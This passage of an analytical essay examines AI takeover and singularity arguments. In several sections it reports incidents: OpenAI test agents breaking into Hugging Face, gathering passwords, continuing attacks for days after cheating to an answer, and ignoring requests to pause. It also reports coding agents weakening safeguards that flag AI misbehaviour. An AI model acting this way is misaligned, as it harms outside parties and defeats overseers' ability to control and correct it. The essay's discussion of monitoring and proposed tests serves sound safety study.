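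Little was public at that point. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the company's first description, in which the models became "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths" to solve it. This fits Kaplan's account well. OpenAI's fuller report in August fits it less well, because most of the agents had already got the correct answer to their task by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read the public version of the test's marking rules, which counted an answer only if the agent had found it by the intended method. OpenAI's internal version had no such rule. In many cases, agents continued the attack for days after finding the answer, which did not improve their scores.

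An agent that simply finished its task and reported back would have stopped earlier. Still, Kaplan is right on an important point, since most of these agents were trying to score well on a test that people had set them, and OpenAI's account does not describe any agent trying to escape for its own sake or to avoid a shutdown.

On the alternative reading, he may be right about all of this, but it is not reassuring. A machine that chooses harmful means to an assigned end can be dangerous without any ends of its own, and MIRI's version of the takeover argument requires only that. The agents that gathered passwords for the group fit that argument on a small scale, because they secured things that are useful for many purposes. The claim that machines have no wants may still be correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion that a machine without wants will never seek power.

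Both readings predict further break-outs during assigned tests, so more of them would not show which reading is right. Researchers would learn more by removing the task's reason to continue, for example by telling agents mid-run that the test was over or that stopping would earn full marks. If the agents then stopped, that would support Kaplan's reading, but if they kept collecting access, they would be pursuing something nobody had assigned. The same would be true of agents that sought out passwords whatever their job, whether translating a manual or checking accounts.

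Another useful test would be to give agents direct prohibitions. If agents only carry out instructions, they should obey a clear order to leave outsiders alone. The institute came close to testing this in its replay, but it gave the model a fact about the target rather than an order.

Agents may notice that they are in such an experiment. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they more often said that they were being tested. They may have better aims, or they may behave better when they think someone is watching, and only their conduct in ordinary work could show which. Outside scrutiny of the OpenAI incident is limited too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to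 look only at 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May.

### Successors and copies

Engineers have long used calculators to design better calculators, and Kaplan is right that programs have helped to write other programs since the 1950s. AI agents differ from these earlier tools in how much of the work they do. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, meaning that AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the extent of this automation and its ultimate effects remain uncertain, partly because benchmark scores may not reflect what happens in real laboratories. They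 propose measuring, among other things, whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it.

OpenAI has already had one failure of that kind. On 20 October it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. A car cannot alter the brakes on next year's model. This difference weakens the induction, because only people changed the abilities of earlier machines and the checks on them. It also makes the one-skill argument less likely to hold for long, since an agent can help build a successor with the skills it lacks.

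Ease of copying matters for AI agents because copying one also copies whatever chooses the steps, so one person can set a great many to work at once. Copies of a calculator app would each still need someone to press the keys. Kelly's specialised machines needed people to combine them, but in July agents from separate test runs were able to pool their discoveries and computing power, and an agent that lacked a skill could ask the others for help. OpenAI judged that this made them much more capable than any one of them would have been alone.

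The pooling did not always work. Some agents got in the way of others' work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI described the swarm as less than "perfectly coherent". Computing power is another limit, because a copied file does nothing until somebody pays for chips to run it or an agent gains access to somebody else's chips. At list prices, the agents that a median OpenAI researcher used in October cost $2,400 a day, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost $23,000.

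Copying also affects who can control an agent. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by only four to eight months. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it held the files, but no developer can quarantine a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Whether people can keep AI a tool

If AI differs from a jackhammer because it chooses its own steps, people could make the comparison hold by not building agents. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work this way, showing people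 its conclusions without acting on them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools of this sort would lose to agents. One reason is commercial, since a system that waits for a person is slower than one that acts. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to do a job that would take a person four hours. If someone has to spend a minute approving each step, the approvals alone take three hours and twenty minutes, which uses up most of the time saved. Gwern's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

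The evidence since then mostly favours Gwern. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Those are large sacrifices, although the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. UK AISI finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets.

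Grace suggested that buyers might prefer machines that follow the rules, and the July incident, which was expensive for OpenAI, gave the company a reason to agree. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The number of weeks its researchers spent on safety work rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of the incident. But the company kept building agents, and spent the money on isolating, monitoring and better training them. Buyers who want reliability may therefore get better-behaved agents and never ask for tools instead.

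In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think the choice is so stark. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they believe this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens objects that this last claim is true by definition, because measuring a human together with an AI counts every improvement in the AI as an improvement in the human.

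Her example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers playing alone. She says the human stopped contributing anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed and believe that people in many other fields already perform close to the limit of what is possible. She answers that AI has surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins and produced new results in proving theorems, and that neither task depends mainly on speed.

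Chess probably shows what will happen to human operators wherever an AI agent becomes better than they are at choosing the steps in a task. Operators who overrule the agent will do worse than those who don't, so fewer will try. Operators can still choose the goal, but they will understand less about how the agent achieves it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has made the most developed proposal for powerful AI that is not an agent. His 2025 paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One forms theories that might explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, rather than relying on a single theory. The system would try to explain the world and would have no goals to pursue in it. Developers now train models to imitate and please people, which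 Bengio thinks gives the models unwanted goals.

A short program could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and describing the result. The designers could leave this loop out, but anyone with a copy of the system could add it, and somebody would want to for the commercial reasons Gwern gives. People would also have to act on answers they could not fully check, which is the problem with the cancer cure in *Superintelligence FAQ*.

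Bengio also suggests that the Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, which would let the world keep using agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. This looks feasible, since OpenAI has built cruder versions. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on records of the July incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also estimates that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July, but it was not running them on the tests involved in the incident.

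## Whether society can change beyond prediction without a takeover

Even if such monitors worked and no AI agent ever again acted without permission, people would control the machines but might still be unable to foresee how they would change society. Cars are a rough precedent. Sceptics of an AI takeover cite them because no car has ever sought power, yet cars rearranged cities and gave oil producers a hold over whole economies, which few people in 1900 foresaw.

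### What people expected of the car

In 1900 the United States had about 8,000 cars, nearly all owned by the rich. *The Literary Digest*, an American weekly, had predicted in 1899 that the "horseless carriage" would get cheaper but never become as common as the bicycle. In 1906 Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, complained that cars were spreading socialism because country people saw them as a display of the arrogance of wealth. Both assumed that the car would remain a luxury. Henry Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and as little as $260 by the mid-1920s, and by 1929 Americans owned about 23 million cars.

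Enthusiasts predicted the car's popularity better than its consequences. Horse manure covered the streets of large cities, and in 1899 *Scientific American* predicted that motor cars would make those streets "clean, dustless and odorless" and relieve much of the strain of city life. In December 1900, in a list of predictions for the next hundred years in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, John Elfreth Watkins wrote that cars would become cheaper than horses and replace every kind of horse-drawn vehicle. He was very nearly right. The science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl is credited with saying that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Watkins did not predict traffic jams. He expected quiet cities, with all fast traffic running above or below the streets.

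A few people did foresee some of the larger effects. H. G. Wells argued in *Anticipations* (1901) that faster transport would spread cities across the countryside, and that a Londoner in the year 2000 might live almost anywhere in southern England. Watkins also expected city workers to move to the suburbs. The growth of suburbs was foreseeable, at least in outline, but a reader in 1901 had no good way to tell that Wells's forecast was better than the one in *The Literary Digest*.

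### What followed

About 7% of Americans lived in suburbs in 1910, and half did by 2000. Railways and trams had started the move to the suburbs, but those suburbs had to be built along their lines. Cars let builders put houses anywhere with a road. Shops and employers followed, and in many places an adult without a car could no longer get to work.

Oil refiners in 1900 mainly sold lamp oil, and petrol was a by-product with few uses. Cars helped make oil a commodity that governments would fight over. In 1973 Arab producers cut off exports to the United States and other supporters of Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. American drivers queued for petrol, and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel.

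In 1896 a car killed Bridget Driscoll, a pedestrian in London, and the coroner reportedly hoped such a thing would never happen again. Road crashes now kill more than a million people a year and are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. Some effects took even longer to appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the combustion engine and climate change as a case in which people recognised a danger only once the technology was deeply entrenched.

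Nobody chose this outcome as a whole, since each driver controlled only one car and no one controlled the combined effect of hundreds of millions of them. In 1923 about 42,000 Cincinnati residents signed a petition for a law requiring a device in every car to hold it to 25 miles an hour. The car trade campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. Later efforts were more successful, and safer roads, vehicles and driving have cut American road deaths per mile driven by more than 90% since the early 1920s.

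Cars therefore show that a technology can change society in ways most people don't foresee while people still run that society. They provide much less support for Vinge's claim about superhuman minds, because he expected a world that people wouldn't understand even while living in it. Traffic jams surprised people, but were easy to understand once they existed.

The car example is also awkward for the sceptics who use it, because if they say that AI will be no worse than cars, they are predicting a century of upheaval and a very large number of deaths, with people in control throughout.

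### Human computers and slide rules

"Computer" was a job title before electronic computers replaced the people who held it. During the Second World War, women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. One path took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed by the university's engineers in 1945, took about 30 seconds. The Computer History Museum treats human computers as the clearest case of people losing their jobs to a machine that did intellectual work. Six of the women became ENIAC's first programmers, a job that had barely existed when they were at school.

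Pocket calculators did the same to the slide rule, which engineers had used for three centuries. Keuffel & Esser, a leading American maker of slide rules, reportedly commissioned a study in 1967 of what life would be like in 2067. The study predicted domed cities and three-dimensional television but not the electronic calculator, which ended the company's slide-rule business within about ten years.

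People soon forget how large such changes were. Marc Weber, writing for the museum, calls this "shifting baselines", a term he borrows from conservationists. A young fisher who has only seen small catches thinks they are normal, and people who grew up with washing machines don't notice that laundresses have disappeared. Society can therefore change beyond anything people's grandparents predicted without anyone feeling they have lived through a turning point.

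### Whether such change deserves the name

All of this is "a glut of technical riches" by Vinge's definition, not a singularity. He also imagined a future without one. Computers would grow very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work. Progress would end, though people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

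Under the looser definition in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the car counts as a singularity, since it arguably changed civilisation radically. So do farming, printing and electricity, which means that calling AI a singularity in this sense tells us very little about it. Vinge's definition, under which only superhuman minds can cause a singularity, is more useful for that reason, but history contains no examples that meet it. The car can still show that great surprise does not require a takeover, but we cannot infer from it how surprising superhuman minds would be.

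Jedlička, a researcher in philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, distinguishes a "technological singularity", which is a threshold in AI itself, from a "social singularity", which is a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and so make it fail, even if its finances were sound. The belief that superhuman AI is coming might similarly set off mass protest, new laws or open conflict before any such AI existed. It might even prevent the AI from being built, which would make the prediction false.

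Jedlička expects the timing and form of such a break to be very hard to predict, since even participants in past revolutions often failed to see them coming. A social singularity would be at least as unpredictable as the car's effects, and people would cause all of it.

### A takeover with a foreseeable outcome

A takeover can also have a predictable result if people know what the machines are trying to do. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots follow an instruction to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over one planet after another, forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. A reader who knows the instruction and believes the robots are competent can roughly predict what life under them will be like. Life would be more predictable than it is now, because people could no longer do much that was surprising.

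Developers may not know a real AI's aims so exactly. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares forecast a specific outcome for humanity, extinction, while leaving open what the AI would do with the planet afterwards. So whether a takeover counts as foreseeable depends partly on whether the question is about humans or everything else.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

AI systems might end up running the world without any of them seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and even if AI improves only in small steps.

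Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that economies and governments serve people. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which the researchers think matters more than it seems, is that these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

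For example, in the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside General Motors' factories and stopped production for 44 days, until the company recognised their union. They could do this because General Motors could not build cars without them. A company that used machines for all its work would not face such a strike.

Earlier machines left most of this dependence in place. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through the arrival of cars and computers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these machines either made workers more productive or took over a narrow task such as arithmetic, whereas AI is increasingly able to decide which calculations are worth doing as well.

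If AI replaced most workers, they would lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers. The competition that favours agents over tools would also push managers to hand over more decisions, even if they didn't want to. People would stop learning skills that they expected AI to master, which would give employers even less reason to hire them.

Governments would face similar pressures. States funded by oil revenue need little from their taxpayers and can ignore them, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same. Rulers are also limited by the fact that police and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against a crowd, and automated forces could remove that limit.

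Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments would not solve the problem by sharing out the wealth that AI produces, because citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

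*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People under a dictatorship may have lost their influence but could still regain it, since dictatorships fall. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could both take away people's influence and keep them from regaining it, because a state with automated surveillance and police might be able to stop a revolt before it began.

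The process might begin with people who use AI rather than with AI acting alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still do part of it.

Jedlička mainly objects that people in these scenarios resist so little. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in his view they all make matters worse. Historically, people who disliked what a technology was doing to them have organised against it, and people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to restore it. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union may protect workers better than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI when it wants to.

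The Cincinnati petition supports both sides. Tens of thousands of people organised against the car, as Jedlička would expect. They lost to an industry that the car had made rich, which is the kind of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth, but if people struggled and lost, the outcome would be the same. He himself warns that societies' luck in escaping earlier technological traps may not last.

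Gradual loss of control is not a takeover as defined here, because people would agree to most of the steps and might object only to the overall result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Bales, who names three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by making them less able to get what they want, and by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. The last two could happen without any AI giving an order.

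### What people meant by "singularity" in 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", which Fortune (2025) took to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Vinge used the event horizon to mean a point beyond which we can't predict the future, but Altman goes on to describe life there. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear but the world will get much richer, and that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because each new wonder soon becomes routine. He claims to foresee the broad outcome but not the details, and finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035.

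In his essay, Altman treats human control of AI as a condition people still have to meet. His first step is to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems act on what people collectively want in the long term. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure readers when, by default, everything would be "not fine".

Musk has used the image of a singularity for several ideas. *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that he posted in early 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", by which he meant AI surpassing human intelligence. The article also cites a 2023 interview in which he said that what followed would be very difficult to predict. He added that if governments waited for a disaster before regulating AI, the AI might already be in control.

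By January 2026 Musk was calling the singularity "a point of no return" and promising abundance for everyone, according to LaPresse (2026). His event horizon now meant that the change would be irreversible, though he apparently thought he could predict what would follow. According to The Economist's description of a July interview, reproduced in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years. He still considered "amazing abundance" the most likely result, and said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he wants governments to send people cheques once machines do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this arrangement to weaken citizens' influence over the state.

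Some definitions of the singularity include loss of control. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point beyond which people can no longer "predict or control" how technology develops. This combines two claims that the car shows are separable. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, requires both that people lose control of AI and that AI sets its own goals and sustains itself. He therefore denied that the Hugging Face incident showed the singularity had arrived. Altman had just said that it had arrived, but he was describing a change that begins with people still in control. The two could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity had arrived.

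Other leading figures are more careful with the word "singularity". According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of the "foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity.

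In November 2026, after AI had proved several famous mathematical conjectures, writers used "singularity" to describe the pace of discovery. Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that a threshold had "clearly been crossed", but that this was not a "post-human Singularity" because human researchers still set the agenda. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, used the word to mean that AI was producing new knowledge, some of which was helping to build better AI. This sense is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Vinge's limit on prediction. Neither Franzen nor Bauschard meant a takeover. The same month, Musk used the word about Tesla's self-driving software and a claim that it had become 25 times safer, according to a Ticker News report that srmanuel (2026) reposted in *Welcome to the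 Singularity*.

The table sorts these cases by who ends up in control and whether anyone can foresee the broad outcome.

| | Broad outcome foreseeable | Broad outcome hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay in control** | Altman (June 2025): greater wealth, familiar lives | The car after 1900; the fast discovery that VentureBeat and Bauschard call the singularity (November 2026) |
| **People lose control without a seizure of power** | Musk in *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026): AI in charge, abundance for all | Kulveit and colleagues (2025): an economy that pursues aims people neither chose nor understand |
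| **AI seizes control** | Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947): safety by force | Musk's warning of 2023, which the Washington Examiner connects with his "event horizon" post of 2025 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Franzen and Bauschard make no general claim about prediction, and they belong in the same group as the car only if Popper was right that new knowledge makes the future harder to foresee. Musk does not describe a seizure of power in the July interview, but he does not rule one out.

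It may also be hard to stay in the top right-hand cell. People who cannot foresee an outcome cannot choose it in advance, so they keep control only by noticing what has gone wrong and correcting it. This worked with cars because people could understand the damage and the cars did not resist, but it was still slow. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and doctors warned about the danger within two years, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

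## How abrupt the change could be

People took 98 years to get leaded petrol out of cars. They could take that long because the danger also grew slowly. The time they would have to correct mistakes with AI depends on how fast it improves, and "fast" can describe two quite different kinds of growth.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Something grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. At 7% interest, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 in ten years, $4,000 in twenty and roughly $1 million in a hundred. The sums get enormous, but they never become infinite, and no point on the curve differs in kind from any other.

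If each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink quickly enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period. A formula for such growth reaches infinity at a definite date, and mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. For example, the formula 100/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, gives 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 40 after seven and a half, and 80 after eight and three-quarters. Each doubling takes half the time that remains, and at ten years the formula has no value. This is called hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its size, but in hyperbolic growth it grows in proportion to its size squared, so a population twice as large adds people four times as fast.

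Yudkowsky applied this arithmetic to AI in 1996, in an argument now known as the speed explosion. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AI programs running on those computers then take over the engineering. The programs now think twice as fast, so if each doubling requires the same two years of work, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years but never exceeds it. After ten doublings the process is about a day and a half short of that limit, and after twenty it is two minutes short.

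Nobody can manufacture a faster computer in two minutes, so the calculation must fail before the doublings become that short. It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the limit moves out to eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down. An explosion therefore happens only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the speed of the workers.

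### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula of this kind for the number of people on Earth. They reasoned that people who can communicate also cooperate against the hazards of nature, so a larger population should live better and grow faster. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, reaching back to the time of Christ:

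N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. All three constants came from the data: 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup>, the exponent 0.99, and the date 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. On that date the denominator is zero and the population infinite. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, von Foerster chose Friday 13 November as a joke, because it was his birthday.

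At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. At the start of 2016, with 10.87 years left, the same calculation gives 16.9 billion.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1985 | 4.4 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
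| 2016 | 16.9 billion | 7.5 billion |

The formula fit the population totals well until the 1990s partly by luck. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. By 1985 the formula required growth of 2.4% a year, while the real figure was about 1.8%. The totals still matched because the real population had started out ahead of the formula. The formula didn't catch up until about 1993, so the change in the underlying process didn't show in the totals for some thirty years.

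Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. But von Foerster's formula would have failed even if people had wanted as many children as possible. As Shendruk notes, it predicted that by the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

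A model that predicts an infinite value must therefore leave out something that starts to matter before the predicted date. The infinite value doesn't show what that is, or whether growth will level off, turn into decline or merely slow down. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted newer data and found hyperbolic growth from about 1700, pointing to infinity in 2030. Population has left that path in this century, and Yakovenko's revised curve peaks around 2030 instead. United Nations forecasters also expect a peak, but about fifty years later.

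The way this formula failed gives little reassurance about AI. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. An AI company can spend its income on computer chips that run more AI researchers, which would restore the loop, and it wouldn't have to wait twenty years for each copied researcher to grow up. Growth from this loop couldn't be infinite either, but it might be very large before it stopped.

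### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Kurzweil thinks the change will be enormous but smooth enough to chart. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computing power a dollar could buy, starting with the punched-card machines of 1900. Each technology, from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits, improved quickly and then reached its limits, but the next one took over and the overall curve kept rising. He used such curves to date the singularity to 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The growth he projects is still finite and continuous at that date.

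Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change, and he and Hanson debated the question at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He thinks a single project could build an AI good enough to rewrite its own code, and that the AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours. His main evidence is human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have traveled to the Moon, while chimpanzees are no closer to doing so than monkeys are. He infers that a modest improvement in the design of a mind may have enormous effects.

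Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like that. Most progress comes from many small improvements, spread over many firms that buy, copy and steal from one another, so no city or company has ever improved fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. For one AI project to do so, it would need an insight far larger than any on record, and would have to keep it from leaking. In Hanson's view, change could still be fast, but the whole economy would move together. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. If machines that can replace human workers bring another jump of similar size, the economy might double every week to a month.

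Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about the significance of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how quickly a simple method could overtake decades of accumulated human skill. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow game, and that a system good at everything would need many more parts. Developments since then have mostly supported Hanson's view on whether progress is local. The leading models come from several companies that spend billions on chips, and rivals match a new ability within months.

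A lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. UK AISI found that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by four to eight months. If abilities double every seven months, that lag makes the leader 1.5 to 2.2 times as capable. If they double every 3.6 months, the range is 2.2 to 4.7. If they doubled every day, a one-week lead would make the leader 128 times as capable. So an intelligence explosion that begins with several close competitors could still end with one of them far ahead, even if nobody kept any secrets for long.

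Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between the two in a 2018 essay. He expects an explosion that starts gradually. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money, so the world should notice. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in a little over two decades, so by this test the run-up has not begun in the economy as a whole. Christiano also responds to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that they were bad at building technology because evolution never selected them for it, not because of any fundamental obstacle, so a small change in what it selected for could bring a large gain. AI companies select for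 useful abilities at every step, which leaves fewer large gains to discover all at once.

### Three loops and the returns to research

None of the four writers specifies what would be improving what. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips and, together with robots, build more chips. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

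| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research at firms that design chips and chip-making machines | Refitting factories and producing a stock of new chips, many months | 65% | A million times |
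| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Building new factories, years | 80% | A hundred thousand times, using energy captured on Earth |

The gains are measured in "effective compute", which treats halving the number of chips a program needs for the same result as equal to doubling the number of chips available. The percentages assume that AI has already taken over the work in question and that people do not interfere through regulation or war.

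The software feedback loop is the most likely to start first and the only one that could be sudden, because it requires no physical construction. According to Davidson and colleagues, it speeds up only if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the research output. Their central estimate is that one doubling of thinking effort gives 1.2 doublings of output.

This is the same condition as in the speed explosion. At 1.2, each doubling of output takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last, but the workers are by then twice as productive, so it takes 11% less time. If the first doubling took three months, output in the formula would reach infinity after a little over two years. But the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and progress would soon slow to almost nothing. At 3.6, each would take 39% less time.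 The evidence doesn't settle whether doublings in the software loop would speed up or slow down, which is why the estimate in the table is about even odds.

Even if software alone is too weak to accelerate progress, the other feedback loops may be strong enough. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. With the slower loops, progress could take quite different paths. In one, a rapid burst of software progress makes AI about a thousand times more efficient, then stalls for years until better chips and more factories arrive. In another, progress starts at the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up as robots build the factories. Davidson and colleagues think a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely because training takes months and the supply of chips is limited,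 though earlier writers took the possibility seriously.

### Rising difficulty, limits and experiments

The most common objection to an intelligence explosion is that easy discoveries come first. Economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip makers had doubled the density about twenty times over that period, so the effort rose by only around 15% per doubling. An explosion is possible with any increase below 100%, so whether rising difficulty prevents one depends on how steeply it rises. The chip figure somewhat overstates the case for an explosion, because it covers money, machines and experiments as well as thinking, and AI researchers would at first supply only the thinking.

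No amount of research can overcome physical limits. A program cannot sort a shuffled list without looking at every item, and once it is close to the fewest possible steps, no one can make it much faster. AI software must have some limit of the same kind, and the human brain gives a rough idea of how far away it is. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person learns with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that the first AI of top human ability might need for its training. Since brains exist, at least that much improvement seems possible. The further factor of ten million that they allow beyond the brain is much more speculative. A limit would eventually end an intelligence explosion but wouldn't prevent one from starting, and even a thousandfold gain would be a shock.

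The objection from chips and experiments seems stronger. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training a model and testing it, which takes chips and time however clever the researchers are. If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, an AI that thought infinitely fast would only double the project's speed. If experiments took a fifth of the time, the project could go at most five times as fast.

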